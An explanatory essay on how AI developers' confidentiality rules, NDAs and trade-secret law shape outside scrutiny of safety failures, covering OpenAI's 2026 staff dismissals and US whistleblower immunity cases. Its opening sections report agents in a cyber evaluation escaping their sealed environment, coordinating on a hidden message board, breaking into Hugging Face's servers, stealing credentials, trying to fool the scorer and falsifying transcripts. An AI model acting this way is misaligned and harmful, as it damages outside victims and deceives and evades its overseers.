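# Company confidentiality and outside scrutiny of AI systems: how evidence of safety failures is kept in and how it gets out

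## What outsiders need to see, and where it is kept

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes call them frontier developers and define them by the computing power they use. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and they also run models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. All of this produces records that belong to the company. When a model fails a safety test, gets past a restriction or damages someone else's property, those records are usually the best proof of it and often the only proof.

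Regulators, courts, researchers and the public all have some claim to know what the records contain, but companies have reasons, some of them good, to keep them confidential. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), written by scholars advising the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including safety practices and pre-release testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more would help only up to a point, because some details ought to stay confidential and readers of a published test score usually can't tell under what conditions the company ran the test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but the point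 about published scores holds regardless.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, inside an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet.

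The fullest chronology is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. OpenAI has a stake in how these events are seen, though much of the report reflects badly on the company. The earliest human sighting it records was around May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out an internal server, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and the cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet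 realise that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant.

The agents were back on the public internet on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public.

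Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) described an intrusion by autonomous AI agents and a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had already gone to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another internal alert led OpenAI to start shutting down its ExploitGym runs, though it still had no sign that they were connected to the intrusion. OpenAI's responders found the connection on July 20, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up. Hugging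 Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it was responsible and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The announcement did not mention the sighting in May or the alerts of June 27 and July 5. Three days later, as executives elsewhere in the industry demanded details, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but would not give a date. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). The public learned of the June 27 alert five weeks after the first admission, when OpenAI chose to disclose it.

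### Which record proves what

An evaluation result is a score and the conditions under which the company obtained it. It is the best evidence of how often a model can or will do something, but poor evidence of why. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Someone with only the scores would assume that those tasks were just hard. OpenAI also had the agents' messages, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198, which is why the company now regards impossible tasks as a significant cause of the affair.

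An investigator needs transcripts to establish motive. A transcript is the stored record of what a model was given, wrote and did, including its written reasoning and its use of tools. OpenAI's first explanation, on July 21, was that the agents wanted the test's solutions. The outside reviewers, who had about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. That is a different failure and probably needs a different remedy, but nobody could have used Hugging Face's server logs to tell which one had occurred. Transcripts are imperfect evidence, though. METR found gaps in many of them and some entries that the agents had falsified.

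Public collections of AI incidents almost never include this material. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say this is because developers contribute to these databases voluntarily and leave out sensitive information, such as an agent's reasoning. They contrast this with aviation, where formal reporting systems collect extensive data on accidents and near-misses. They propose that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give these to investigators on request.

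System documentation covers how the company trained the model, what standing instructions it gave and what software it wrapped around the model. Failures often originate in one of these, and the cause can be hard to find even with full records. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce the effect. An outsider without the training records would have had little chance of discovering that. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report on the attack omits the specific instructions it gave the agents, and OpenAI did not answer her question about the omission.

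Monitoring alerts are crude records, often just a time and a type of suspicious activity, but they show when a company first had reason to look. Without the alerts of June 27 and July 5, OpenAI would appear to have spotted trouble on July 19 and disclosed it within two days. Including them gives the account in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, published the day the report came out.

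Internal messages and records of risk decisions, such as chat threads, tickets, minutes and sign-offs, show what people did about an alert. OpenAI's report gives the on-call staff's advice of June 27, but not their reasons or whether anyone objected. A court or regulator deciding whether the company was careless would probably want those messages more than anything else on the list.

An incident timeline puts all of this in chronological order, but it is also the record most open to selection, because someone at the company compiles it afterwards and decides where it starts. The table of events at the end of OpenAI's report starts on April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to the internal server, while the report's narrative starts on May 8. Readers cannot find out whether anything worth knowing happened in between.

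Outsiders also need the model itself, the only item here on which anyone can run a new experiment. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that its commercial products use. It also wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. Both claims may well be right, but checking them would require the models, the monitor and the transcripts, and OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the damage. That is sensible containment, but it also prevents outsiders from examining the most useful piece of evidence.

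Hugging Face could prove that a break-in had happened and how far it went. Forlini observed that Hugging Face's post-mortem included lines of code and evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text. A few other firms whose services the agents had used held fragments of the evidence. OpenAI held all the records that bear on what caused the break-in, the motive behind it, any warnings, and the decisions made.

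This was a favourable case for outsiders because the agents attacked somebody who kept logs and was willing to publish. On July 19, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. That episode had no outside victim to report it, and the public knows about it because OpenAI published an account.

### The legal terms

Four terms come up whenever someone tries to get such records out.

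A **confidentiality agreement**, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a contract in which an employee or visitor promises not to disclose a company's non-public information. The promise usually covers far more than valuable secrets, including things like embarrassing emails. Someone who breaks it risks dismissal and a lawsuit. An NDA can also help outsiders get access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies show their most sensitive material to a few auditors on site under a restrictive NDA, reasoning that a company will show more to people who have promised not to disclose it.

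A **trade secret** is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The protection comes from law, so it can bind people who never signed an agreement. Companies have a reason to be strict, because an owner who doesn't control who sees its documents may lose the protection. A method for training a model easily fits the definition, while the bare fact that an alert went off on June 27 fits it much less well. But one document often contains both kinds of information. A transcript of an agent misbehaving, for example, may also reveal a good deal about how the company trained it.

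**Removal** means taking or copying company records to a place, device or account that the company does not control, even if nobody else sees them. An engineer who forwards an incident log to a private email account has removed it, and that alone may breach company rules.

A **protected disclosure** is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it is about and who receives it. Legal protection for making a report does not necessarily cover copying documents to support it.

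### Knowing, saying and proving

Knowing a fact, being free to state it, and holding a document that proves it are three different things, and a person can have any one without the other two. Public debate about AI whistleblowers tends to conflate them.

On July 16, Hugging Face was free to speak and had a detailed log, but it didn't know the central fact, which was whose agents these were. The OpenAI responders who investigated the June 27 alert knew that agents were using a message board and a shared server to move around the network. But an employee in that position under an ordinary confidentiality agreement can't simply tell the newspapers, and one who left the company the next day would no longer have the alert, the ticket or the transcripts.

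If the law had allowed such a person to go to a regulator at the time, the regulator would have had one individual's recollection, which the company could dispute or play down as a routine false alarm. That might be enough to start an inquiry, especially if the person remembered the specific tool, date and evaluation, because the regulator would then know what to ask for. It would rarely be enough to finish one. A leaked document is harder to dispute but provides less context. A journalist who had only the June 27 alert would see suspicious activity on a research network but learn little about whether it mattered.

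Knowledge was also scattered inside OpenAI. One team had seen the message board in May, the responders came across it in June, and in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still had not registered that it existed. An honest insider who is free and willing to speak can therefore still be wrong about how serious a problem is, because another team has the records that would settle the question.

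### The ways out

Evidence can leave a developer, or outsiders can produce some of their own, by these routes:

- The company publishes an account itself, choosing the contents and the date.
- A victim or business partner publishes what its own systems recorded.
- An employee takes or keeps documents, which the law permits only in limited circumstances.
- An employee reports to an authority or another permitted recipient, with or without documents.
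- The company invites outside investigators in after an incident, on terms the two sides negotiate.
- Embedded assessors work inside the company continuously, with access similar to an employee's.
- Researchers test the model from outside, through its inputs and outputs alone.
- Outsiders check a claim against records that never leave the company.
- Governments require incident reports or demand documents, as Alabama's attorney general did with a subpoena to OpenAI in August 2026.
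- The parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's records through discovery, often under a court order that limits who else may see them.

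## Company rules that keep documents inside

People who work at a frontier developer have usually agreed not to take its records out or talk about them. Company security systems limit what they can open and copy, and log what they do. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork also put departing employees' shares at risk.

### What employees sign

AI companies' agreements with their staff mostly become public through leaks and lawsuits. The form that many Silicon Valley companies base theirs on is easier to find, because firms attach it to their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In it, the employee promises to hold confidential information "in strictest confidence", both during the job and afterwards, and not to disclose it to anyone without written authorisation. The form defines confidential information as "any Company proprietary information, technical data, trade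 secrets or know-how" and gives a long list of examples. The promise has no expiry date and applies whether or not disclosure would harm the company. Under wording like that, the alert that reached OpenAI's responders on June 27 would almost certainly count as confidential, even though it is a weak candidate for a trade secret.

The same form requires employees to hand over records, data and notes when they leave, and commits them not to "keep in my possession, recreate or deliver to anyone else" anything of the kind. Because this covers recreating documents, someone who writes out an incident report from memory has arguably broken the promise. The form comes with a certificate for departing employees to sign, confirming that they have kept nothing, so anyone who has kept something must either admit it or sign a false statement.

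Employers commonly require staff to do company work on company laptops and accounts, which lets the security team see which files someone opened, copied or sent, and end that person's access at once. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it limits how much data can leave the computing environments that hold its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and requires a second person to authorise access to the weights.

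Companies also restrict which staff can see what. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used a practice called "information tenting", under which staff developing its o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared office space. This reduces what any one thief can steal, but it also means that fewer people can witness a failure, and each of them knows less about it.

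A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even when the criticism is based only on public facts. People often confuse it with an NDA. A researcher who has signed only an NDA can call the company reckless but can't reveal the test results that led to that view. If the researcher has also signed a non-disparagement clause, they can't safely call the company reckless either.

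Dismissal is the easiest penalty for a company to use. Most American employees work "at will", meaning the employer can fire them without giving a reason, let alone proving one in court. A lawsuit is slower and riskier for the company, but the court can award damages and order the employee to return the files.

### The companies' case for secrecy

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China. Cases like this show why a company might ban employees from putting its documents in personal accounts.

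Theft of a model's weights would be worse than theft of documents, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards and without the developer knowing. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) counted 38 distinct ways an attacker might try to get the weights, some of which rely on insiders. They recommended, among other measures, giving fewer people access.

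In October 2026 a former OpenAI engineer faced a criminal charge over the alleged bugging of a conference room. Free Press Journal, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, described the accused as Saudi and said executives used the room for meetings. The accusation is unproven, and it concerns eavesdropping rather than a researcher raising safety concerns. But a company dealing with such an allegation will probably be suspicious of any outside contact it can't explain.

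California, where most of the leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, so engineers can usually move straight to a rival. Their old employers have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI, which enforces strict rules on its own departing employees, denied this. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because it alleged too little about what OpenAI itself had done. Apple also brought a trade-secret suit against OpenAI in 2026.

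Two more reasons apply specifically to transcripts. Transcripts of ordinary use contain what users typed, which can include medical problems, legal trouble and other people's names, and those users never agreed to let an employee take copies home. Transcripts of a dangerous failure can also be dangerous to release. A full record of the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, would probably contain working intrusion methods, and perhaps passwords and keys that the agents stole.

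These are good reasons to control the removal of documents. They are weaker reasons to forbid someone to state that an alert went off on a certain date, and they don't justify a ban on criticism. Some of the companies' critics accept controls on removal. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked for the freedom to raise concerns about risk publicly, so long as trade secrets stayed protected.

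### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Under one termination document, the employee had to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units".

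Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later valued it at about $1.7 million. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he pointed out that the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still prevented him from disclosing what he had seen there.

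Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on May 18 that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in the paperwork, and that he had not known about it. Four days later Vox published leaked documents. Until then the public had only former employees' descriptions and Altman's apology to go on. The documents included the founding papers of the company that held the equity, which gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' stakes and carried Altman's signature, though the signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

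The next day, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released people who had already signed it, unless the company had promised not to disparage them in return. In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI responded that its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process.

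Those 2024 commitments are the latest public statement of the exit terms, and what people have done since is consistent with them. In September 2026, while still employed at OpenAI, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A person leaving OpenAI today can apparently keep their equity and criticise the company, but confidentiality obligations still prohibit them from taking the records or describing their contents.

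Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms but had not tied them to vested equity. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The same question arose at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, two years later. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in Britain, left in October 2026 because she objected to Google's growing involvement in military AI. She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from ever criticising Google, and that she had decided to ignore it. British colleagues then found similar clauses in their own contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, which draws on a Washington Post report of November 3. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion, and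 staff asked the company to remove the clauses.

The Post reported on a non-disparagement clause, although the A.V. Club called it an NDA in *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Removing the clause would let researchers criticise Google but not publish its documents.

Google gave them part of what they wanted. An executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees, and a spokesperson confirmed that new contracts no longer extend the ban past the end of the job. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns, but it left the old contracts unchanged. One anonymous employee, whom the A.V. Club quoted from the Post, said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That may be unfair, since companies often leave old terms in place out of inertia. But a researcher deciding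 whether to give an interview still has to weigh a signed contract against an executive's assurance, and Google could settle the matter with a short letter releasing everyone from the old restriction.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff is the most important recent test of how these rules work, but the public still doesn't know what the three did.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026, and OpenAI confirmed them the same day. The company told CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*) that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and it also alleged a pattern of misconduct. It did not name the employees or any outside organisation, and Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three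 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, noted that it did not indicate what kind of information had been shared.

The Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the recipient was a group that tests AI models, and that some of the information concerned how OpenAI builds its systems, as Constantin (2026) relayed in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*. Bloomberg's account rests on one anonymous source, but if it is right, the company had an ordinary commercial reason to object.

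The Journal identified the three as Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had been posting about the dangers of AI for weeks. On September 10, Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI had publicly tolerated these posts, which is some evidence, though far from conclusive, for its later insistence that it did not fire anyone for speaking out.

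On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Each also posted a separate explanation, and the three accounts, which Forlini (2026) collected in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, differ a good deal.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, the company was developing its policies as it went, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

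Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, so he often talked to outsiders. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the case had nothing to do with outside groups. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

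The three also denied being the source of a leak about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They had heard rumours of an allegation about a memo to the board, but nobody had raised it with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

OpenAI replied on October 9, calling the matter a "breach of trust" and writing that the three researchers had violated "clear policies" on sensitive information. In the statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a number of violations, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

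According to later reports, OpenAI had checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had not mentioned this. Constantin (2026) described it in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, an article on a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Altman on October 29. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, and nobody can infer from their absence what they said, though they would naturally worry an investigator. All three deny ever having passed confidential OpenAI material to outsiders.

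The public accounts establish that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and made a general accusation against them, but not what information they passed on, who received it, whether it was confidential, or which policy each of them broke. The lawmakers asked OpenAI for most of these details by November 13. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a label the researchers don't claim in their own letter. Korbak and Balesni presented their outside contacts as part of their jobs, and Wang described an IT failure.

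The disagreement seems to be about who decides what is sensitive. Balesni says in his defence that he removed the sensitive details, but an employee's judgement of what is sensitive doesn't bind the employer. OpenAI says its policies were clear. If they were, it could have published them when Korbak and colleagues asked it to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

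OpenAI had already had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said that he had checked a safety document for sensitive material before sharing it with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company objected to a line about its planning for advanced AI. In each case, an employee thought a document was safe to share and the employer later decided it was not.

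That uncertainty matters more for outside scrutiny than who was right in the three cases. Outside investigators depend on staff who will explain what a log means or mention that another one exists. If those staff don't know which answer could get them fired, the careful ones will say less. The three wrote that former colleagues were already afraid to speak. The three are not neutral, but the incentive to say less is clear without their account.

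### Speaking without documents

Several researchers left the industry in September 2026 and tried to warn the public. The Straits Times reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned and warned that the leading laboratories were "gaming with our lives" by racing to build ever more powerful models. Joe Benton and Josh Engels, who also left that month, gave interviews to NBC News. All three spoke in general terms.

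Warnings like these are useful because they show the public that informed people are frightened, but they give a regulator nothing to check. A statement that a company is moving too fast doesn't identify a model, test or date, so the company can reply that it takes safety seriously, and no evidence could contradict either claim. Liguori had an easier task at DeepMind. She objected to military work, and Google's decision in 2025 to drop its commitment not to pursue AI for weapons was public, so people could follow her argument without an internal document.

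A witness who gives more detail is more likely to breach the confidentiality agreement, and the company can still reply that the witness saw only one project. The company can also release the one document that helps its case, while the witness has no way to produce the others.

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, the House Democrats wrote, citing the New York Times. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If so, they knowingly accepted a risk, which is far more serious than missing an alert. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the group, on August 31. Casar could only write again to ask about them. A letter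 from individual members of Congress has no legal force, and OpenAI holds the emails or meeting notes that would show who said what.

Korbak has the same problem with his own dismissal. Nobody gave him the reason in writing. He says a manager told him it was about METR, but OpenAI has declined to link the two.

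## When an employee may lawfully take documents

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring. If the employees had kept a record of the warning, the company could not easily contradict them. But even when the law fully protects an employee for making a report, the employee can still be fired or lose a lawsuit for copying the documents that support it.

An employer that finds documents missing can sue under trade-secret law, for breach of the confidentiality agreement, or for conversion (the civil wrong of keeping someone else's property). It can also dismiss the employee or ask prosecutors to bring charges. A defence against one of these actions often does not apply to the others.

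### The federal trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets American companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court, also contains the main protection for people who pass such secrets to the authorities. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), an individual who discloses a trade secret is not criminally or civilly liable under any federal or state trade-secret law if the disclosure meets the section's conditions.

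The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. The employee can approach the official directly or indirectly, for instance through a lawyer. The list excludes journalists, academics and outside evaluators, so the immunity would not cover the kind of disclosure to a safety organisation that the Wall Street Journal reported in the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI. The list also excludes foreign governments, even though the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute are among the bodies best able to understand a failed evaluation. A member of Congress is presumably a federal official, but an employee who disclosed documents to one would be relying on that assumption.

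The disclosure must be in confidence. As Berkeley law professor Peter Menell explained in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), officials and attorneys already have legal duties to protect secrets, so a company loses little commercially when one of them reads its documents.

The employee must also be acting "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The violation need only be suspected, so the employee doesn't have to be right about it. The word "solely" is more restrictive. If someone gives a report to a lawyer partly to investigate wrongdoing and partly to get a better severance deal, the company can argue that the second purpose defeats the immunity.

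The section also lets an employee include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can show the secret to their attorney and use it in the case, as long as any filing that contains it is under seal. Employers must give notice of the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or refer in those contracts to a policy document on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees.

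The largest gap in the immunity is that it may not cover copying. It covers "the disclosure of a trade secret", but an employee usually has to copy a document before disclosing it. The criminal provisions in the same chapter list copying, downloading and photographing as well as communicating, which shows that Congress distinguished copying from disclosure. The act's civil provisions also treat acquiring a secret by improper means as a wrong in itself. A company can therefore argue that an employee who is immune for disclosing a document is still liable for downloading it.

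Menell reads the section as allowing employees to share company documents with their attorneys. For files the employee could already open at work, that is probably the better reading, because permission to give a lawyer a document is of little use to someone who is not allowed to have it. The argument is much weaker for someone who breaks into a restricted folder, because the section expressly does not protect otherwise unlawful acts such as "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

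The criminal risk is smaller than the long list of forbidden acts suggests. Ordinary trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An engineer who copies a training method for a new employer fits that description, but it is hard to see how a researcher who copies records of a failed test for a regulator would.

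Prosecutors used to argue that employees broke computer-crime law whenever they used a work system for a forbidden purpose. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected that argument by nine votes to two in *United States v. Nosal* (Powell, Carome and Chipman, 2012, *En Banc Ninth Circuit's Nosal Decision Restricts Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's Reach*). The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. An employee who opens a file that their own account can access is therefore probably not committing a federal computer crime, even if company policy forbids it, but one who borrows a colleague's password might well be.

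The immunity also does not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its model, with a little effort to get around its safeguards, can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. Unless the release violates some law or regulation, an employee who gives the test results to the government has no suspected violation to report, and so no immunity. Recent AI statutes have made some failures, and some false statements about them, unlawful, so employees can now suspect a violation in more cases.

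### Proving the immunity in court

Timothy Loftus was a director of disability insurance benefits at Unum, an American insurer. On September 21, 2016, a company lawyer interviewed him for an internal investigation into Unum's claims practices. The following Sunday, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with two boxes and a briefcase. Two days later he returned in the evening and left with a shopping bag full of documents. Two days after that, he left with his company laptop and another bag that looked full. He eventually returned the laptop, but he gave the papers to his lawyer, who made copies.

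Unum sued Loftus for theft of trade secrets and conversion. Loftus asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the immunity protected him because he had given the documents to an attorney to investigate suspected violations. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, Judge Timothy Hillman (2016) refused. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to take the complaint's allegations as true, and Unum's complaint didn't show which documents Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of them to his lawyer, or whether he had other plans for them. Hillman treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which means the defendant has to establish the facts supporting it.

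Hillman also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, destroy every copy, and give nothing to anyone else without the court's permission. He based the order entirely on the conversion claim. The immunity covers only trade-secret law, so Loftus might have had to give up the documents even if it had fully protected him from the trade-secret claim. Hillman thought the order would do Loftus little harm because he could ask for the documents in discovery if he ever sued Unum, but he left open in a footnote whether Loftus would get them.

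Menell thinks the ruling defeated the purpose of the immunity, which was to spare whistleblowers the lawsuit. He argues that an employee who swears that the documents went only to a lawyer or an official, and only for the permitted purpose, should be dismissed from the case unless the employer has concrete evidence to the contrary. He adds that the order presumably stopped Loftus from giving the papers to the government. Hillman had held it against Loftus that he hadn't filed a whistleblower suit. Menell's objection to this is strong, because nearly all such cases start before anyone has filed anything. But Hillman's decision was difficult, because Unum didn't know what was in the bags and believed they probably included customers' health records.

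Courts have since ruled both for and against employees who claimed the immunity. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) compares Loftus's case with *Christian*, in which a judge dismissed a claim because of the immunity. The former manager had disclosed her employer's secrets to her own attorney under a court order, as Grimes explained in *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, so the ruling offers little reassurance to someone who copies files on their own initiative. Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense* describes a later case, *Argos v. Young*, in which the employee had started a whistleblower suit. The judge still refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim, because the company alleged that much of what he took had nothing to do with that suit.

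Some of the difference is procedural. Seyfarth Shaw noted that Unum had sued first, so the judge could consider only its version of events. An employee's lawyer might get around this by filing an answer with the employee's own facts and then asking for judgment. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggested that this might have changed the result for Loftus. Either way, an employee with a good defence may need a lawyer and several months to establish it.

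### How courts judge removal

Outside trade-secret law, American courts have no single test for when an employee may lawfully take documents. The best-known rulings concern sex discrimination, fraud on the government and banking, and none involves an AI developer. Some address whether the employer could fire the employee, and others address whether it could sue them.

Kathleen Niswander, a claims manager at the Cincinnati Insurance Company, had joined a class action accusing the company of discriminating against women over pay. Her lawyers asked her for any documents related to the case. She sent some that might have been relevant, but also confidential files on customers' claims that contained nothing about discrimination. She believed that these would jog her memory about specific instances of retaliation, according to Ohio Employer's Law Blog (2008). The lawyers then had to turn everything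 over to the company in discovery, and the company fired her. Judge Ronald Lee Gilman wrote the opinion in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states. The court asked whether her handing over of the documents was reasonable in the circumstances, and weighed six factors, which Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case Involving an Employee's Disclosure* (2008) sets out:

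- how the employee obtained the documents
- who received them
- what they contained, considering both the need for confidentiality and their relevance to the complaint
- why the employee handed them over
- the scope of the employer's privacy policy
- whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

At most, the first two factors favoured Niswander. She lost even though she had given the files only to her own lawyers, because the files had no bearing on her claim.

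Joyce Quinlan was head of human resources at Curtiss-Wright, a New Jersey company that had promoted a man over her whom she considered less qualified. According to Fisher Phillips' *When Is It Okay for an Employee to Steal Trade Secrets*, she searched files she could access in her job and copied more than 1,800 pages, some containing colleagues' Social Security numbers and salaries. She gave them to her lawyers and sued for discrimination. The company learned of the copying when her lawyers produced the pages in discovery, but it took no action. Some weeks later she copied the man's latest performance appraisal, which she had seen through her work. Her lawyers used it to question him under oath, and the company fired her for theft.

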